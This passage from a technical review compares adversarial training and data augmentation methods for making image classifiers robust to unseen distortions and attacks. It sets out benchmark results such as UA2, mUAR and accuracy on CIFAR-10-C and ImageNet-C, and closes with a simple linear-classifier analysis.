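| L2 | 300 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| L2 | 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2 | 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
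| L2 | 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

With L∞ training, the mUAR peaks at about 42 and falls to 31.8 at the largest radius. As the radius increases from 4 to 32, robustness to the L∞ attack itself rises from 72.1 to 88.1. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose a radius of 16 or 32 and get a network that handles other attacks worse than one trained at radius 4.

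Kang and colleagues conclude that L∞ training at large radii fits networks to L∞ distortions and makes them less robust to others. The fall in clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on distorted images, does not seem to explain this, because the L2-trained network with a radius of 4,800 has an even lower clean accuracy (68.3%) and still reaches an mUAR of 50.5. The L∞-trained networks even become less robust to L2 pixel changes, with their UAR falling from 73.6 to 41.9.

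At small radii, the choice of norm makes little difference. L∞ training at radius 4 gives a clean accuracy of 83.9% and an mUAR of 42.3, while L2 training at radius 600 gives 84.7% and 40.0. L2 training does better only at larger radii, where it continues to improve while L∞ training declines.

Training on both L∞ and L2 attacks adds almost nothing to training on L2 alone. For each image, Kang and colleagues computed both attacks and trained on whichever gave the higher loss. This took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Pairing L∞ with another attack could even reduce robustness. A network trained only on Elastic reached a UAR of 91 on that attack at the largest radius, but one trained on both Elastic and L∞ reached 43.

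Kaufmann and colleagues also found that the L2-trained network scored higher on UA2 than the L∞-trained network on the full ImageNet task. Under an ordinary L∞ pixel attack with a radius of 4/255, the L∞-trained network did better, with 38.9% accuracy against 34.1%.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | CutMix | L∞ training, 8/255 | L2 training, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
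| Elastic | 4.4% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Mean (UA2) | 1.6% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The whole advantage of L2 over L∞ training in this table comes from JPEG. Without the JPEG attack, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. One possible reason is that JPEG's transform of each pixel block roughly preserves L2 distances but not L∞ distances, which would make the JPEG attack more like the changes the L2-trained network saw in training. Both networks still do better than the ordinarily trained network on the other seven attacks, where it averages only 1.8%.

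On CIFAR-10, results conflict on whether L2 or L∞ training gives the higher UA2. In one comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 45.8% for L2 training with a radius of 1 and 41.5% for L∞ training with a radius of 8/255. In another, L2 training with a radius of 2 reaches only 21.4%, against 39.8% for L∞ training. Clean accuracy is 95.5% with the larger L2 radius and 82.3% with the smaller one. A larger radius should lower clean accuracy, so the two radii may be on different scales.

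### Augmentation methods that mix labels

CutMix does much better than AugMix on UA2, and so does Moex, which swaps the average level and spread of a network's internal values between two training images. Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 6.0% for both CutMix and Moex, with clean accuracies of 78.6% and 79.1% respectively. AugMix and DeepAugment together reach 1.8%, with a clean accuracy of 75.8%. The order is nearly reversed on ImageNet-C, where the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment gave the best results and CutMix hardly helped.

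How much combining AugMix and DeepAugment improves UA2 depends on which baseline is correct. Kaufmann and colleagues list the ordinary ResNet-50 at 1.0% in the comparison of augmentation methods and at 1.6% elsewhere. The combination's score is nearly double the first figure but close to the second. Scores vary by only about 0.1 points with the random starting point of the search, so the baselines must differ for another reason, such as different network weights or attack settings. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with adversarial training, but it makes the combination's low score, below that of AugMix or DeepAugment alone, hard to interpret.

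Unlike AugMix and DeepAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Moex blend the labels of two training images, so the correct answer for an image might be 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much these *soft labels* contribute to robustness under attack. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without soft labels and measured accuracy under small pixel changes.

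| Training | Without soft labels | With soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6% | 16.7% |
| Mixup | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| CutMix | 14.5% | 21.1% |
| AugMix | 3.8% | 44.2% |

Without soft labels, Mixup is no better than ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that its apparent robustness comes from the labels and not from blending the images. CutMix keeps much of its advantage without soft labels, so the labels do not fully explain that advantage.

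The table's figures appear to come from FGSM, and soft labels may only make its single step less effective. Under PGD, Mixup's accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 0.4% for ordinary training. The same concern applies less strongly to the UA2 scores of CutMix and Moex because UA2 uses many steps, but no one has shown that those steps work equally well on networks trained with blended labels.

### Small pixel changes

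For a network trained only with augmentation, small optimised pixel changes are an unseen distortion. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues attacked such networks with 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius for small images. The table gives error rates under attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Cutout | 96.0% | 98.5% |
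| AutoAugment | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Mixup | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| CutMix | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| AugMix, without consistency loss | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| PixMix | 82.1% | 92.9% |

Only PixMix and AugMix improved on ordinary training, and even with PixMix the network misclassified more than four in five images. On ImageNet, every augmentation method in the study fell to zero accuracy at this radius. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked an L∞-trained ResNet-50 at the same radius and it kept 46.8% accuracy, but it had been trained on this kind of change.

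PixMix also falls well short of adversarial training on attacks that neither method trained on. On the CIFAR-10 version of the 2023 benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 15.0% with PixMix and 7.4% with ordinary training. L∞ adversarial training with TRADES reached 37.3% at a radius of 4/255 and 41.4% at 8/255, and adding PixMix raised both scores. The PixMix network was smaller than the others, which may explain some of the gap.

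Later studies mostly repeat the test with small pixel changes. On CIFAR-100, *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) found that AugMix and AutoAugment did no better than ordinary training against weak or strong PGD attacks, while adversarial training did better. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) take it as established that AugMix alone does not protect against adversarial examples.

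Wang, Li and colleagues found small gains for AugMix under PGD. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 0.4% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 13.2% and 6.0%, but these are doubtful because AugMix had only 3.9% accuracy under FGSM. A well-tuned PGD attack, which takes several steps, should lower accuracy at least as much as single-step FGSM with the same radius.

AugMix's small gains may come from the many altered images it produces that stay close to the originals. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, measured the L2 distance between original and altered CIFAR-100 images for five augmentation methods. AugMix produced many images at short distances, PixMix produced a few, and DeepAugment produced almost none. They found that methods with more nearby images improved robustness more consistently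 across corruptions, attacks and changes of image style. Random images near the original still cover only a tiny part of the images a search can reach, which would explain why the gains are small.

These later studies provide little evidence about optimised snow, fog or wood grain. *Position* notes that most research on unforeseen attacks still focuses on imperceptible changes. The direct comparison between augmentation and adversarial training on visible distortions therefore comes mainly from the 2020 and 2023 versions of one benchmark, created by overlapping teams.

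### The cost in clean accuracy

The L2-trained ResNet-50 with the highest UA2 classifies 56.1% of clean images correctly, 20 percentage points less than the ordinary network. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, training with smaller radii lowers clean accuracy less.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Radius | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| CutMix | – | 78.6% | 6.1% |
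| L2 | 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L2 | 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| L2 | 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |
| L∞ | 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L∞ | 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |

Raising the L2 radius from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by nearly 7 points and raises UA2 by less than 2 points. An L2 radius of 3 gives better results on both measures than an L∞ radius of 8/255. At the smallest radii, adversarial training has no clear advantage over augmentation, because CutMix has nearly the same UA2 as L2 training with a radius of 1 and is over 9 points more accurate on clean images.

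Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that attackers distort a share q of all images, each with one of the eight core attacks at random, and leave the rest clean. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × UA2

The L2-trained network with a radius of 5 loses 20.0 points on clean images and gains 12.3 on attacked ones, so it breaks even with the ordinary network when q is about 62%. With a radius of 3, the break-even share is about 56%. The network with a radius of 5 breaks even with CutMix when about 74% of images are attacked. These shares are implausibly high for a photo library. For an ad blocker or a content filter, errors on attacked images may matter far more than errors on ordinary ones, so adversarial training could be worthwhile at a much lower share. But even the best of these ResNet-50s misclassifies about six in seven attacked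 images.

Clean accuracy fell much less in the 2020 study. L2 training with a radius of 150 lowered it from 86.7% to 86.6% on ImageNet-100 and nearly doubled the mUAR, from 14.0 to 27.1. Part of this gain comes from how mUAR is scored, since it includes weak attacks that a model trained with a small radius can resist.

Extra training images can also prevent most of the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training, at least on small images. Kaufmann and colleagues tested networks trained on a generated set of CIFAR-10-style images that was 1,000 times larger than the original dataset. The network adversarially trained with an L2 radius of 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a UA2 of 51.2%, compared with 95.8% and 7.4% for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

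## Experiments that combine the two approaches

Networks trained with both data augmentation and adversarial training usually handle unseen distortions better than networks trained with only one of them. The benefit of adding the second method varies widely. In a few experiments, the combined gain matches or exceeds the sum of the separate gains. In others, the second method helps a lot against attacks but hardly at all against random corruptions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on small images.

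### PixMix with TRADES

Kaufmann and colleagues combined PixMix with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and measured UA2. Their results table also includes networks trained on generated images and networks trained with Meta Noise Generation, which uses several kinds of pixel attack during training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| PixMix (smaller network) | 95.1% | 15.0% |
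| TRADES, L∞ 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| TRADES, L∞ 4/255, and PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| TRADES, L∞ 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| TRADES, L∞ 8/255, and PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L∞ 4/255, generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| L2 0.5, generated images | 95.2% | 51.2% |

Adding PixMix raised UA2 by 7.8 points at the smaller radius and 6.0 at the larger one, and it also raised clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. TRADES with PixMix at 4/255 had 7 points more clean accuracy and nearly 4 points more UA2 than TRADES alone at 8/255.

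Adding PixMix makes adversarial training worthwhile at a lower rate of attack. By the formula used earlier for ImageNet, TRADES alone at 4/255 does as well as ordinary training when attackers distort about 18% of images. With PixMix, that share falls to about 10%.

Whether the two gains add up is less clear. PixMix alone scores 7.6 points above ordinary training, close to the 7.8 and 6.0 points it adds to TRADES, which suggests that they nearly do. But the PixMix-only network was a WRN-40-2, with about 2 million parameters, while the TRADES networks were WRN-28-10s, with about 36 million. A WRN-28-10 trained with PixMix alone might score well above 15.0%, which would mean the gains overlap more than these results suggest. The comparison between TRADES with and without PixMix is unaffected, because those networks are the same size.

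Some of the improvement may come from training on images that resemble the attacked ones. PixMix blends dense patterns into photographs, and the Wood, Kaleidoscope and Gabor attacks also lay patterns over them. Scores for each attack would help test this, since the resemblance should help less against Elastic or JPEG.

Kaufmann and colleagues report this combination only for CIFAR-10. Results could differ on full-size photographs, because adversarial training reduces clean accuracy much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and leaves UA2 much lower.

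### Generated training images

A larger training set, generated with a diffusion model, helped adversarial training more than PixMix did. A diffusion model is a network that creates pictures by gradually removing noise. At an L∞ radius of 4/255, the network trained on this set had a UA2 of 51.5%, 14.2 points higher than the network trained with TRADES on the original 50,000 images. The networks came from different training projects, so the extra images may not explain the whole difference.

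With L2 training on the generated set, the break-even share of attacked images falls to about 1%. This requires a good image generator for the task and enough computation to train on its output. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report adding PixMix to the generated images. PixMix and the generated images both give the network more varied training data, so PixMix might add less there than on the original dataset.

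Generated images also improve robustness to random corruptions without adversarial training. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined them with style transfer, the repainting used in Stylized ImageNet. Their models reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.9% on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. Repainting made the generated images less realistic by a standard measure, but training on them still helped. The method also worked well with TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit to each image, but not with some other augmentations, so adding more variety does not always help.

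### Training on a wider range of attacks

Training on more kinds of image changes is another way to prepare a classifier for unseen attacks. Meta Noise Generation (MNG) trains a network to produce the pixel changes that most improve a classifier's resistance to several Lp attacks at once. A classifier trained this way reached a UA2 of 51.1% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 88.9%.

MNG's UA2 of 51.1% is 11.3 points higher than that of the better baseline, L∞ training at 8/255, which scored 39.8%. In their main text, Kaufmann and colleagues compare MNG with a weaker baseline from the same comparison, L2 training at a radius of 2, which scored 21.4%, so the gain looks like 30 points. The gain is about 5 points over another L2-trained network they list elsewhere, which has a UA2 of 45.8%, but MNG's clean accuracy is more than 6 points higher than that network's.

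MNG improved results, but Kang and colleagues (2020) gained almost nothing by adding L∞ attacks to L2 training. They used the more harmful of the two attacks for each image, while MNG learns which changes to use. This difference may explain why MNG did better, although the two studies also used different images and scores.

*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) replaces the Lp limit with a limit on LPIPS, the measure of similarity based on a network's internal values. The attacker may make large pixel changes as long as the original and altered images produce similar internal values. *Variation regularization* (VR) adds a penalty to the loss when the network's high-level internal values vary too much. Kaufmann and colleagues tested both on ImageNet-100 with ResNet-50s.

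| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, radius 4,800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT and VR | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT's UA2 is only 1.2 points higher than that of L2 training, whereas the paper's main text gives a lead of 3.6 points over a baseline of 22.6%. PAT's clean accuracy is also 3.4 points higher than that of L2 training, which is arguably the more useful difference. Adding VR raises UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.6, making PAT with VR the most robust but least accurate network in the table.

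PAT's advantage does not extend to random corruptions. Kireev and colleagues tested a faster version, Fast PAT, on ImageNet-100-C. Its accuracy was 45.2%, below the 47.5% of ordinary training, largely because its clean accuracy was only 71.5%. At the highest severity, however, it reached 29.1%, compared with 25.4% for ordinary training. They used an existing Fast PAT network that had been trained to resist attacks, so training with a smaller perturbation limit might have improved accuracy on mild corruptions.

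### RLAT: a cheaper form of perceptual training

PAT is slow because its limit is itself defined by a neural network. Kireev and colleagues define the LPIPS distance between images x and x′ as

d(x, x′)² = sum over layers l of αₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖₂²

where φₗ(x) is the list of values that image x produces at layer l and αₗ is the weight of that layer. PGD can enforce an L2 limit by rescaling the change, but LPIPS has no such shortcut, so an attack has to find an approximate projection by repeatedly running the network. Fast PAT avoids the projection by penalising large distances, but it still takes ten attack steps for each batch.

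Kireev and colleagues' faster method, RLAT (relaxed LPIPS adversarial training), starts with a simplified distance that uses only one layer. The network is split at that layer into two parts, f(x) = h(φ(x)), so φ turns the image into internal values and h turns those values into an answer. The attack is then

max over δ of L(h(φ(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

Let u stand for the change in the internal values, u = φ(x + δ) − φ(x). The same problem becomes

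max over δ and u of L(h(φ(x) + u), y), subject to ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε and u = φ(x + δ) − φ(x)

The second condition requires that some real change to the image produces u. RLAT drops this condition, which leaves

max over u of L(h(φ(x) + u), y), subject to ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε

This is an ordinary L2 attack, applied to the internal values instead of the pixels, and its projection is again a simple rescaling.

Dropping the condition gives the attacker more freedom, so the highest loss in the relaxed problem is at least as high as in the original one. The network may also train on internal values that no image could produce. For example, if one internal value always equals a pixel's brightness and another always equals twice that brightness, any change to the pixel changes both, but RLAT can change one without the other.

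The full method changes the values at several layers at once, including the input image. Each layer has its own limit:

εₗ = (1/l) · (dₗ/d_in) · ε

Here l is the layer's position, dₗ is the number of values in the layer, and d_in is the number of values in the image. For example, if the fifth layer had ten times as many values as the image, its limit would be twice the basic limit ε. Kireev and colleagues chose this rule only because it worked better than the alternatives they tried.

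RLAT computes the gradients for all these layers together, takes one full-length step in each, and trains on the result. On CIFAR-10, training took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training, 1.3 for single-step Lp training and 9.4 for Fast PAT. Even with the relaxation, RLAT networks resisted LPIPS attacks better than Fast PAT networks did when Kireev and colleagues tuned both for random corruptions.

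### RLAT on top of augmentation

RLAT improved every augmentation method that Kireev and colleagues combined it with. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Images | Other training method | Without RLAT | With RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | None | 74.6% (95.1%) | 84.1% (93.1%) |
| CIFAR-10-C | DeepAugment, with CAE only | 85.3% (94.1%) | 87.8% (93.6%) |
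| CIFAR-10-C | AugMix without consistency loss | 86.6% (95.0%) | 88.5% (94.8%) |
| CIFAR-10-C | AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6% (95.0%) | 89.6% (94.8%) |
| ImageNet-100-C | None | 47.5% (86.6%) | 48.8% (86.5%) |
| ImageNet-100-C | Stylized ImageNet | 53.7% (86.6%) | 54.3% (86.5%) |
| ImageNet-100-C | AugMix without consistency loss | 52.3% (86.7%) | 54.8% (86.8%) |
| ImageNet-100-C | AugMix with consistency loss | 59.3% (88.4%) | 61.1% (87.1%) |

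On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT raises accuracy by 9.5 points when added to ordinary training but by only 1.0 when added to the full version of AugMix. The second gain is smaller partly because AugMix leaves fewer errors to remove, but RLAT also removes a smaller share of them, 9% compared with 37% for the ordinary network. The two methods therefore seem to fix many of the same mistakes.

On ImageNet-100-C, by contrast, RLAT adds more when combined with AugMix. It adds 1.3 points to ordinary training, 1.8 to full AugMix and 2.5 to AugMix without its consistency loss. Augmentation may let the network benefit from adversarial training that does little on its own, but these differences are small and come from single runs.

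On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues tried six radii for RLAT with AugMix and kept the one that scored best on the test corruptions. Scores vary by about 0.2 points between runs, so picking the best of six equally good radii would add about a quarter of a point on average. The 1.0-point gain over the full version of AugMix is therefore probably real but slightly overstated.

Much of the gain does not depend on the perceptual distance. Without the consistency loss, AugMix reached 87.8% with L∞ training, 88.3% with L2 training and 88.5% with RLAT. With the consistency loss, L∞ and L2 training both gave 89.0%, which is 0.4 points more than AugMix with that loss but no adversarial training. That difference is close to what chance and the choice of radius could produce.

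RLAT helps most when corruption is severe. Adding RLAT to DeepAugment raised accuracy from 91.0% to 91.7% at the mildest level of CIFAR-10-C and from 77.3% to 81.6% at the most severe. It also narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 8.7 to 6.1 points with DeepAugment and from 6.5 to 5.4 points with the full version of AugMix.

The experiments tested these combinations on random corruptions. Kireev and colleagues describe attack tests of RLAT, L2 training and Fast PAT on their own, so it is unknown how much RLAT combined with AugMix helps against optimised distortions.

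A related method called RobustAugMix puts the adversarial image inside AugMix's consistency loss. It replaces one of the two randomly altered copies with an image x + δ* found by PGD:

L(f(x), y) + λ · JS( f(x); f(x_aug); f(x + δ*) )

The first term uses the clean image, as in TRADES, while the second penalizes differences between predictions on a randomly altered copy and an adversarial copy. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that, on X-ray images, the method stayed robust to noise and attacks and raised clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. However, it was less accurate under attack than adversarial training.

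### AdA: searching over a network's weights

The methods above use random augmentation alongside an adversarial search. Other methods use the search to choose the augmentation itself. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to DeepAugment. Its method, AdversarialAugment (AdA), also sends each image through an image-to-image network with altered weights, but it uses gradients to find the alterations that most raise the classifier's loss.

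If c is the image-to-image network and w its weights, the attack is

max over δ of L(f(c_{w+δ}(x)), y), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ / ‖wᵢ‖₂ ≤ ν for every layer i

The limit ν applies to the relative change in each layer's weights. With ν = 0.015, a value that Calian and colleagues found suitable for CIFAR-10, a layer whose weights have an L2 norm of 20 may change by at most 0.3. Small weight changes can still distort an image badly, so the program also measures the structural similarity between the original and distorted images and scales back any change that is too severe.

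Calian and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for AdA with EDSR, the super-resolution network that DeepAugment also uses. The attack columns give accuracy under strong pixel attacks, including AutoAttack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, 0.5 | L∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
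| AdA | 15.5% | 93.4% | 9.3% | 41.1% |
| AugMix | 12.3% | 96.1% | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| AugMix and AdA | 9.4% | 96.2% | 6.9% | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 11.9% | 92.6% | 3.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepAugment and AdA | 12.4% | 91.2% | 26.3% | 56.3% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 95.4% | 2.9% | 23.2% |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 7.8% | 94.9% | 18.6% | 50.0% |
| L2 adversarial | 17.4% | 91.0% | 67.1% | 79.8% |

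Adding AdA to training that already uses both augmentation methods lowers error on random corruptions by less than 0.2 points, but it more than doubles accuracy under the L∞ attack and raises accuracy under the L2 attack from 2.9% to 18.6%. On this dataset, AdA's search mainly helps against attacks. AdA never searches over pixels directly, so these pixel attacks are unseen distortions for it. L2 adversarial training, which trains on such attacks, still gives much higher accuracy against them.

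Combining the methods can also reduce robustness. Adding AugMix to AdA lowers accuracy under the L∞ attack from 41.1% to 35.1%. The choice of image-to-image network affects the results even more. AdA with CAE, the compression network, blurs small images so much that clean accuracy falls to 75.2%. Its error on CIFAR-10-C is 29.2%, about the same as with ordinary training.

Calian and colleagues also trained networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, reducing the photographs to 128 × 128 pixels to save computation. They attacked these networks with 100 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

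| Training on ImageNet, 128 × 128 | mCE | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, 0.5 | L∞ attack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4 | 74.9% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepAugment | 73.0 | 72.3% | 18.2% | 0.7% |
| AdA with EDSR | 79.6 | 73.1% | 32.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepAugment and AdA with EDSR | 65.6 | 73.6% | 42.7% | 12.8% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 70.1 | 71.6% | 16.1% | 0.4% |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA with four networks | 62.9 | 69.3% | 27.1% | 3.9% |

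Here, combining DeepAugment and AdA improves robustness by more than the sum of their separate gains. DeepAugment alone lowers mCE by 9.4 points and AdA alone by 2.8, while the combination lowers it by 16.8. Accuracy under the L2 attack rises by 2.8 points with DeepAugment, 17.5 with AdA, and 27.3 with both. The combination also has higher clean accuracy than either method alone, though slightly lower than ordinary training.

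This is the best evidence in these experiments that combining random and searched changes works on varied photographs, but the attacks are weak. The L∞ radius is 1/255, a quarter of the 4/255 common on ImageNet, and accuracy falls to 1.2% at 2/255. Calian and colleagues did not use visible optimised distortions such as Snow or Wood, so the results are little guide to performance on UA2.

AdA also needs more computation during training than DeepAugment. DeepAugment can save its altered images before training, but AdA has to search for new ones as the classifier changes, which takes several backward passes for each batch. The amount of computation is therefore closer to that of adversarial training.

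### AugMax: searching over mixing weights

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random choice of edits but uses gradients to choose how to blend the results. For each image, it searches only for the three chain weights w and the share m of the original image that give the highest loss.

The chain weights must be positive and add up to 1. To keep them valid during the search, the program adjusts three unrestricted numbers p and converts them with the softmax function:

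wᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / [exp(p₁) + exp(p₂) + exp(p₃)]

In the earlier AugMix example, the chains turned a pixel value of 0.5 into 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and random mixing gave 0.476. AugMax could put nearly all the weight on the first chain and none on the original, giving almost 0.2. Because AugMax can only blend the original and its edited copies, it cannot create the fine pixel patterns that PGD finds.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue that training images should be both varied and difficult. They plotted an ordinarily trained network's internal values for 300 images from three classes. AugMix images of each class were spread over a wider area, but few were near the boundaries between classes. PGD images were near the boundaries but crowded into a small area. AugMax images were both spread out and hard to classify.

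On its own, AugMax improved only slightly on AugMix. Wang, Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of AugMax's images and changed the network's normalisation layers to handle that variety. In each layer, half the channels go through instance normalisation, which rescales each image separately. The other half go through batch normalisation, with separate settings for clean and altered images, as in AdvProp.

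With this change, AugMax beat the previous best results by 3.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.5 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.8 on the corrupted Tiny ImageNet and 0.7 on ImageNet-C. Part of the gain comes from the new layers, so these figures overstate what the search alone contributes. AugMax uses an accelerated attack, which kept training time on ImageNet to about 1.5 times that of AugMix. These benchmarks contain random corruptions, so they do not measure how well AugMax resists optimised distortions.

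### Adversarial noise training

*Adversarial noise training* (ANT) searches for a harmful type of noise instead of a harmful change to each image. Rusak and colleagues trained a small network to turn random numbers into noise that raises the classifier's average loss over many images and noise samples. A fixed L2 norm limits the size of the noise. The first version generates noise independently for each pixel, and a later one allows patterns up to 3 × 3 pixels, which can look a little like snow.

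The classifier and the noise network train in turns, and the program periodically starts a new noise network from scratch. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has the current noise, and 20% has noise from earlier stages so that the classifier stays robust to it. Without the earlier noise, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower.

Much less learned noise than Gaussian noise is needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify an image. The median L2 norm required was 16.2 for learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise. However, training on learned noise gave only slightly better results on ImageNet-C than training on well-chosen Gaussian noise.

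| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C accuracy | Accuracy without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT, 3 × 3 patterns | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| ANT and Stylized ImageNet | 52.6% | 50.6% |

The last column is the fairer test of unseen distortions, since Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. In that column, ANT does no better than training with Gaussian noise and is 3.4 points behind AugMix. Adding stylized images helps more than the search does. On all of ImageNet-C, ANT alone raises accuracy by 11.2 points and Stylized ImageNet alone by 6.0. Combining them raises it by 13.4 points, less than the sum of their separate gains. Kireev and colleagues later added RLAT to ANT, and accuracy on ImageNet-100-C rose slightly, from 57.7% to 58.3%.

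ANT also helps little against pixel attacks. Under a very small L∞ attack (about 0.25/255), accuracy was 18.1% with ordinary training, 28.1% with Gaussian noise, 28.6% with the first version of ANT and 58.5% with adversarial training. ANT's search produces one type of noise for all images, while an attacker can fit the pixel changes to each image.

### Preparing the attack before training

Wang, Li and colleagues built a more recent method, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA), which aims to avoid the extra computation of searching during training. UAA is a network that adds pixel changes within an L∞ radius of 0.03, or about 8/255. They trained it for ten passes through the data to raise a classifier's loss, and reset the classifier's weights at random before each pass to keep UAA from learning the weaknesses of any one classifier. They then froze UAA and used it like any other augmentation,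 together with existing augmentation methods and soft labels.

On CIFAR-10, the combination of UAA and AugMix reached 92.3% clean accuracy and 48.8% accuracy under PGD. AugMix alone had 92.0% and 4.8%. This comparison exaggerates UAA's contribution because the AugMix network did not use soft labels. With soft labels, AugMix reached 44.2% under FGSM, about 10 points below the combination's 54.6%, whereas the difference under FGSM in the main comparison was 51 points.

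The CIFAR-100 scores are doubtful for the same reason as AugMix's. The UAA combination had higher accuracy under PGD (30.5%) than under FGSM (19.5%). AutoAttack would be a better test.

On larger changes, UAA has no clear advantage over random augmentation. Wang, Li and colleagues tested three other groups of image changes on CIFAR-10. The UAA combination scored 52.9% on what they call pixel changes, 64.2% on distortion changes and 83.7% on geometric changes. RandAugment, which applies random edits from a fixed list, did slightly better on pixel changes (53.3%) and 3 points better on geometric changes (86.7%), while AugMix did 3 points better on distortion changes (67.1%).

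## Why robustness carries over: theory and diagnostic experiments

A network that handles random distortions well can still fail on almost every optimised one. This is true of even the simplest kind of classifier, and the gap between its performance on random and optimised distortions is easy to calculate.

### The gap in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Suppose the weights all have the same magnitude w but mixed signs, and every pixel value changes by ε.

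- In the worst case, every change pushes the score the same way. Each value contributes wε, so the score moves by d · wε.
- If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel. Each has a variance of (wε)², the variances add up to d(wε)², and the typical movement is the square root of that, √d · wε.

The worst-case change therefore moves the score √d times as far as a typical random change, which is about 55 times for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 388 times for a 224 × 224 one.

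Suppose the classifier errs only if its score falls by at least four times the amount that random changes typically move it. On the larger images, random changes then cause an error about once in 32,000 tries, but an attacker can cause one with changes only 1% as large as the random ones (4/388). If better training doubles this safety margin, random changes almost never cause errors, but the attacker still needs changes only 2% as large.

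Trying many random changes hardly helps an attacker, because the best of 1,000 moves the score only about 3.2 times as far as a typical one. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' finding that searching 1,000 random settings did far less damage than PGD.

Training on random changes can leave this weakness in place because a classifier can resist random changes by adding up many weak clues. If every pixel carries the same small amount of evidence, using four times as many pixels quadruples the score but only doubles the typical shift that random changes cause in it. The largest shift an attacker can cause also quadruples, so the extra pixels give no added protection against an attack.

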